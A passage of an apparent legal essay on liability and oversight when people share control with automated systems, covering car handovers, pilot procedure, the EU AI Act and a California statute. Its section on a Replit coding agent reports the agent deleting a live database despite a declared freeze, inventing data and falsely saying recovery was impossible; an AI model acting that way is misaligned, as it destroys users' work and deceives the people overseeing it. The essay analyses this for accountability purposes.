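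The parties may be unable to predict which doctrine applies. Abraham and White point out that someone who carelessly lends a car to a visibly drunk person is liable to anyone that person harms by driving it. But an injured patient who unreasonably ignores medical advice can't recover anything for the harm that following it would have prevented. In 2022, members of the American Law Institute voted 36 to 33 against replacing that bar with a percentage reduction in damages. A maker whose system tempts drivers to look away resembles the person who lent the car, while a driver who ignores the system's warnings resembles the patient. Which comparison a judge finds more natural could change what both the maker and the driver should expect to pay.

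### Models of automated cars

Economists have applied similar reasoning to automated cars, although mostly to cars that nobody supervises. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), a preliminary draft, models an accident between an automated car and another person, such as a pedestrian. The maker chooses in advance how wide a range of situations the car can handle. Within that range, the car avoids every accident at no further cost. Outside it, the car contributes nothing to safety, and the other person has to take all the care.

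In this model, a court has to ask whether the maker designed for a wide enough range, since it makes no sense to ask whether the software took reasonable care at the moment of the crash. Talley finds that a no-fault rule, which leaves the loss on the victim, gives the maker no reason to widen the range. Under strict liability with no defence, the other person takes no care and the maker overspends to compensate. Rules under which carelessness affects liability, including strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, can do better.

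Even those rules may need higher damages. Ordinary damages cover the crash but not the precautions other people take because of the car's limits, so a maker might save money by deliberately missing the standard. Talley would divide the cost of those precautions by the chance of a crash and add the result to the award. If the loss was 1,000, the precautions cost 15 and the chance of a crash was 1 per cent, the addition would be 1,500 and the award 2,500. The maker would then pay for other people's precautions, much as the driver pays for the maker's under Wittman's charge.

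*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) simulates traffic that mixes automated cars with human drivers. The humans took less care around automated cars than around each other, and their care kept falling until automated cars made up about 70 per cent of traffic. Crashes still became rarer overall because the automated cars were very careful. But when the simulated maker cared much more about production costs than about crash losses, adding automated cars made the roads more dangerous until they reached about 40 per cent of traffic. These results depend on assumed costs, not on observations of how drivers respond to liability. The model also leaves out cars with shared control, which would require a much better account of how people interact with machines.

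A later model, in Langlais and Li's *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), does include a change of control, between an automated mode and a human-driven mode. The maker is responsible for maintenance in automated mode, and the user for taking care in human-driven mode. Both take the right amount of care under either strict liability or negligence, although the maker may spend too much or too little on research. But Langlais and Li assume that everyone can see which mode suits the conditions and uses it. This rules out unsuitable handovers, so the result doesn't apply to a crash like Banner's.

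Another proposal, "manufacturer residual liability", gives the human a reason to take care as well. *Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) proposes making operators and victims liable for their own negligence and the maker liable for the remaining losses. Parisi explains in *Liability or no liability?* that the maker would pay even without a defect or malfunction. In the worked example, a careful driver would spend 15 on care and the maker would bear the remaining risk of 10, which gives it a reason to keep improving the system. But if the maker owes nothing when the driver is careless, it has no reason to make the machine rescue him, which is much the same weakness as the 20 per cent share has.

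### Is it fair to choose a rule by its incentives?

Many lawyers and philosophers would object to this approach. They think a damages claim is about a wrong that one person did to another, and that a court should decide what the wrongdoer owes for it. If a jury thinks a maker is 40 per cent to blame, it would be odd to tell the jurors to write 20 per cent so that other drivers will watch the road. Neither the maker nor the injured driver is responsible for what those other drivers do.

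The 20 per cent share is especially hard to defend. It makes drivers careful by leaving careless ones unprotected, even though the maker could save an expected 90 by spending 30. If a passenger or pedestrian is hurt, someone who made no mistake suffers in order to keep drivers careful. A maker whose system fails to respond to a truck it could easily have avoided should not escape responsibility just because fear of a crash makes drivers take more care.

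Economists can reply that the people hurt in crashes also have a complaint if a better rule would have prevented those crashes. That is a serious argument if the figures are reliable. But nobody has measured the real values that 15 and 30 stand for in a handover, so a court would be making a particular person poorer because of a guess about how others will behave.

A charge for unsuitable handovers avoids part of this conflict because the jury can still say what it thinks about blame. It also treats two drivers who make the same mistake alike, whether or not a truck pulls out in front of them. But it would be unfair to a driver who reasonably believed the road was suitable, perhaps because of the maker's advertising or because the car accepted the handover without a warning. If the car could have recognised the road and refused the handover, fining only the driver would punish a mistake the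 maker could have prevented.

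## What must people and makers do when they share control?

Whether a driver deserves a fine for a bad handover depends on what the driver and the maker each should have done, and when. The duties in this table apply to driver assistance. No court or legislature has adopted them as a set, but existing doctrine supports each one.

| Moment | Person's duty | Maker's duty | Legal support |
|---|---|---|---|
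| Before the handover | Judge whether the road, weather and traffic suit the system | State the system's limits and block use outside them | Contributory negligence; warning and design defects |
| At the handover | Keep driving until the system confirms that it has taken over | Accept or refuse clearly | Section 452 of the Restatement, under which a duty shifts only when someone else takes it on; design defects |
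| After the handover | Watch as closely as a person reasonably can | Detect inattention while the driver still has time to act | The lookout duty in *Brouse*; design defects |

### Before the handover

A driver must take reasonable care in deciding to switch on automatic steering, as in any other driving decision. The law firm Burges Salmon suggested a stricter rule when the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consulted on self-driving cars. Under that rule, a person who hands over control as planned, within the operating conditions, would stop being responsible once they activate the system. A person who hands over outside those conditions, or when an accident is imminent, would remain responsible.

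This rule works well for a driver who presses the button a second before a collision, but it is too simple for a handover on the wrong road because it leaves out the maker whose car accepted control there.

Drivers can judge the conditions only against limits the maker has disclosed. Tesla disclosed a good deal. The Florida District Court of Appeal noted that its manual told drivers not to use the cruise control where traffic conditions were constantly changing, and that Tesla labelled Autosteer a beta version to encourage vigilance.

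Ford was less open about one limit of its BlueCruise system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph, so that it would not brake for signs and bridges. The manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention this limit, so a driver who had read all of it could still have expected the car to slow down.

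A better manual might not have saved anyone, since one driver was looking at the navigation screen and the other had been drinking. That is a reason to block unsuitable use as well as warn against it. Ford already limited hands-free driving to mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, but it didn't limit the hands-on version this way. Hands-free driving could also continue through roadworks if the lanes stayed open and wide enough. In the second crash, the car was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

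Some conditions change after the driver has made a reasonable choice. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, told the Commissions that a car could check the forecast along its route against the conditions it is designed to drive in before setting off. Such a car could warn of fog an hour ahead, which a driver can't be expected to predict from a clear sky.

### What pilots do at the handover

Pilots have a spoken procedure for passing control to each other. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), guidance from the US aviation regulator, recommends it because numerous accidents had happened when pilots misunderstood who was flying, especially during lessons. When an instructor gives control to a student:

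1. the instructor tells the student, "You have the flight controls";
2. the student immediately replies, "I have the flight controls"; and
3. the instructor repeats the first statement.

The instructor should also visually check that the student has the controls. A student giving control back must keep flying until the instructor claims it. In *You have the flight controls*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, a flying instructor adds that both pilots should know who is not in control, as well as who is.

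In a car, the driver's button press corresponds to the first statement and the car's confirmation to the second. The driver does the visual check by glancing at the display. The most useful part of the procedure is the rule that a pilot keeps flying until the handover is confirmed. The Kenya Airways captain announced that he was engaging the autopilot, but it did not engage, and neither pilot confirmed that it had. A driver who keeps steering until the car confirms the handover is much less likely to leave a moment when nobody is driving.

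The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, the insurers' research centre, wanted self-driving cars to use a similar "offer and confirm" process when control passed in either direction. Pilots exchange the whole task of flying, so the process fits self-driving cars better than driver assistance. Driver assistance controls steering and speed while the driver watches the road, so a chime that seems to mean "I have the controls" could mislead. The confirmation should state what drivers still have to do. Tesla's did this fairly well, with an instruction each time to keep their hands on the wheel.

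A car must also be able to block a handover. BlueCruise engages only if the lane markings are visible, the car is in the middle of the lane, and the driver is looking ahead and applying force to the wheel. These checks should stop a driver who is already looking at a phone from handing over control, but they would not have stopped Jeremy Banner if he looked up for a moment to switch the system on.

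A driver who isn't looking at the road can also take back control by accident, by nudging the wheel. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, recommended safeguards against this. A car might check where the driver is looking, or ignore steering inputs too slight to be deliberate.

If a full exchange of control (pressing the button, waiting for confirmation and checking the display) takes two seconds, a car at 69 mph travels about 62 m in that time. Nobody can complete the exchange in the last second before a collision. A driver who tried would have a poor argument under section 452 that the duty had passed, because the foreman in the Restatement's example had agreed to guard the trench before the workman went home.

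### How closely must the person watch?

After handing over to driver assistance, the driver must still watch the road. But the law holds drivers to the standard of a reasonable person, and reasonable people watch poorly when a machine is driving. A jury can allow for this when it considers how aware the driver was of the risk. A driver whose mind wandered after an uneventful hour deserves a smaller share of the blame than George McGee, who chose to search the floor for his phone.

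The FAA has a sensible rule for flying instructors, who supervise much as these drivers do. Instructors should stay within the limits of how quickly they can spot trouble, choose a response and carry it out, and should never let a student exceed those limits. This restricts what the student may do instead of assuming that the instructor can correct any mistake. A carmaker could likewise stop its system from driving faster than an ordinary supervisor can manage. Ford let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

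In a self-driving car, the person may look away but must be able to respond to a transition demand, which is the car's signal to take back control. In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission therefore recommended making it an offence, at first, to sleep or use a hand-held phone while the car drives itself. People could read email on a built-in screen that cut out when the demand began.

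The maker, in turn, must detect when a driver has stopped paying attention. Ford's BlueCruise alerted drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road could reset the alert. Before the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver alternated between looking at the windscreen and taking much longer looks at the navigation screen. In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the camera could not tell whether the driver was watching the road or looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB recommended that Ford add up short distractions over a longer period and detect phones held in the driver's line of sight.

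### A warning that comes too late

Even a monitor without these faults may be too slow just after a handover. At Delray Beach, the force on the wheel disappeared 7.7 seconds before impact, and hard braking had to start 2.2 seconds before impact to stop the car. That left 5.5 seconds for the system to issue a warning and for Banner to respond. The slower his response, the sooner the warning had to come:

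| If Banner needed this long to take over | Latest useful warning after the force on the wheel disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 8 seconds | No warning could have come in time |

Tesla's system had given Banner no warning nearly eight seconds after he let go of the wheel. In its hands-on mode, Ford's system waits 15 seconds before warning a driver who has let go, so its first warning would have come about seven seconds after Banner died. Ford's system also warns drivers who look away for five seconds. If Banner had looked away when he let go of the wheel, that warning would have come 2.7 seconds before impact. If he had then reacted in 1.5 seconds, the car would have hit the trailer at about 46 mph instead of 69, which might still have killed him.

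A maker can't rely on an inattention warning to protect a driver who stops watching immediately after the handover. At 69 mph, a five-second timer, a quick reaction and hard braking together take 8.7 seconds, or nearly 270 m. The maker has to protect the driver over that distance in some other way. Blocking Autosteer on roads with cross-traffic would have worked at Delray Beach, however inattentive Banner was.

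A maker could also use a much shorter timer for the first ten seconds after each handover. Drivers hate constant warnings, but they might tolerate stricter monitoring for that long. If the system never detected inattention in that period, the maker could argue only weakly that its monitoring made the handover safe. A claimant would still have to prove that a quicker warning was feasible and that it would have made a difference. Judging by the table, the second would be hard to prove if the driver was slow to respond.

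### Should a person in a self-driving car have to step in?

A driver using driver assistance has to brake for a danger the system has missed. It is less clear what a person must do when the car is self-driving and nobody expects them to watch. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018) asked whether it should be a crime for the person in the driving seat to know of a risk of serious injury and fail to take reasonable steps to avert it.

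In one example, a car edges forward through pedestrians without detecting an injured person lying in its path. Bystanders shout for it to stop. The person in the driving seat understands what is happening but does nothing. The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth argued that the law may punish a failure to act when a life is in danger, the situation is urgent or the person is specially able to help. All three conditions are met here, and the person is specially able to help because they are sober, qualified to drive and sitting near the controls.

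The proposed offence covered only a risk that the person actually knew about. A jury could infer from the circumstances that the person must have known, but could not convict because the person should have known. The Commissions worried that juries would confuse the two in practice.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission report that 49 of the 126 people and organisations that answered supported an offence, 27 opposed it and 50 gave some other answer. Supporters included groups representing pedestrians and cyclists. McLaren Applied Technologies, an engineering company, thought there was little point in having a person in charge without such a duty. But supporters disagreed about whether the offence should also cover people who had failed to keep watch, which would in effect turn a self-driving car back into driver assistance.

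Opponents mainly worried that a duty to act would cause bad interventions. TRL, a transport research company, described someone on a motorway who looks up, sees a collision ahead and steers into the next lane, killing a motorcyclist they had not noticed. Direct Line, an insurer, thought people could be liable for the damage if they intervened wrongly and guilty of a crime if they wrongly did nothing. The law firm Mills & Reeve feared that the person and the system might each act as though the other were responsible for safety.

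Burges Salmon pointed out that a duty that applies only when people actually know of a danger gives them a reason to watch as little as possible. This matters less in a self-driving car, where the person is allowed to look away, than it would in Banner's.

A duty to stop the car, not steer it, would answer much of the objection about bad interventions. Burges Salmon suggested letting the person only request a safe stop, and the insurer AXA proposed a safety button for exceptional circumstances. Stopping would save the injured person in the Commissions' example, though it could be dangerous in a fast motorway lane. Scottish advocates thought their law on culpable and reckless conduct already covered the most extreme cases.

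In their 2022 final report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded that a car should not count as self-driving if its safety depends on a person responding to anything except a clear and timely transition demand. They were wary of the exceptions made elsewhere. Under French law, the person is expected to make way for emergency vehicles, and under SAE's scale, a Level 3 user is expected to deal with a burst tyre. The Commissions noted that even attentive drivers often handle a burst tyre badly, and that 612 people died in crashes involving one in the United States in 2019. They suspected that lists of exceptions might be based on the system's limits rather than on what an inattentive person can do.

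That is a good rule for deciding what a maker may rely on, but it doesn't show that the person who ignores the shouting bystanders has done nothing wrong. The law can forbid a maker to count on a rescue and still blame someone who knew of the danger and could have ended it by pressing a button.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides duties of oversight for "high-risk" systems between the maker, which it calls the provider, and the deployer, usually the organisation that uses the system. These systems include many used for recruitment and credit scoring. The Act leaves cars mainly to separate rules on vehicle approval, so these duties would not have applied directly to Autopilot.

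Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

1. understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when something is wrong;
2. remain aware that they may come to trust it too much;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
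5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

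Together, the two articles sensibly require the maker to make oversight possible and the deployer to choose someone able to do it. But neither sets a minimum time for a person to notice a problem and act. A stop button is useful when someone can see a machine going wrong slowly, but of little use if the harm is complete before anything appears on the screen.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

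### California's rule against blaming the machine

In California civil lawsuits, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The word "used" means the rule covers drivers too. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the section, and the governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025.

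The section keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Defendants may also present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Senate amendments to the bill made this explicit. A carmaker in California can therefore still argue that the driver was 67 per cent to blame. It presumably can't ask the jury to assign a percentage of the blame to the software, which is neither a person nor a legal entity.

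The section does not make anyone liable merely because an AI system caused harm. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, people in the state were already responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care, and a claimant must still prove a careless act, a defect or some other ground for liability. Its main effect is to rule out treating the AI system as a superseding cause.

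Under the remaining defence of foreseeability, a company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did. A judge will sometimes struggle to distinguish this from the argument that the system acted by itself, which the section forbids. The company should have to show what it tested and why the danger was not apparent, because calling the system unpredictable only restates the forbidden argument.

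### The coding agent that deleted a database

Software agents raise the same questions about timing when they act on a user's files. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a Replit agent that wrote and ran code on his instructions. Lemkin reported in public posts that he had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent then ran a command that deleted his live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

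Lemkin had no realistic chance to stop the command once it was running. He had a better chance to prevent the harm earlier. He had already complained that the agent was overwriting code and inventing data, so he had reason not to trust it with the only live copy. But Replit presented its product as suitable for non-programmers, who might not know to keep development work away from live data.

Replit had the best opportunity to prevent the deletion, well before the command ran. It could have separated the live database from the development database, or made the agent wait for approval before deleting anything. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The speed of that response suggests that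 the precautions were practical, though companies often learn which precautions matter only after something goes wrong.

At Delray Beach, the driver went outside a limit the maker had stated. Here the user stated the limit, and the product could not reliably enforce it. In both cases the maker could have built in a restriction instead of relying on an instruction. If people had to approve every command, they would tire of it and soon click "yes" without reading. Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo would interrupt them much less often.

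The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. If he had believed the message and given up, a court would have had to consider Replit's responsibility for the false information as well as for the deletion. Under California's new section, Replit could not have defended itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but it could have argued that Lemkin was careless to give the agent access to live data. Their contract would also have mattered.

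### Can oversight become a way to blame the user?

When a person has a duty to oversee a machine, its maker can blame that person instead. The idea of a moral crumple zone is based on this danger, and the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission cited it as a reason not to make people respond to outside events without a transition demand. It could also arise under the AI Act. Suppose an employer asks a clerk to check 480 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. The clerk has one minute for each, and may be the first person the employer blames for a mistake that would have taken ten minutes to find.

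A person's duty should extend only to what they could know and do. A clerk who reviews an AI's decisions should answer for approving one that was obviously wrong, but not for missing an error they could not have found with the information and time they had. The employer should answer for the workload it set, and the AI's maker for any failure to show the clerk the information needed. Negligence law already supports this approach, because it requires only reasonable care and holds people liable only for harm their carelessness caused.

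A limit like this could reward people who avoid learning about dangers. To prevent that, "could know" has to include what a person would have learned by looking where they had agreed to look. A driver using driver assistance has agreed to watch the road, while a person in a self-driving car has not. The limit also gives makers less reason to hide a weakness, since they can't blame users for failing to guard against something they hid.

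By this test, it is fair to blame Banner for choosing a road with cross-traffic and for not watching it, but not for failing to respond to a warning the car never gave. Tesla was much better placed than he was to know how long he could go without a warning.
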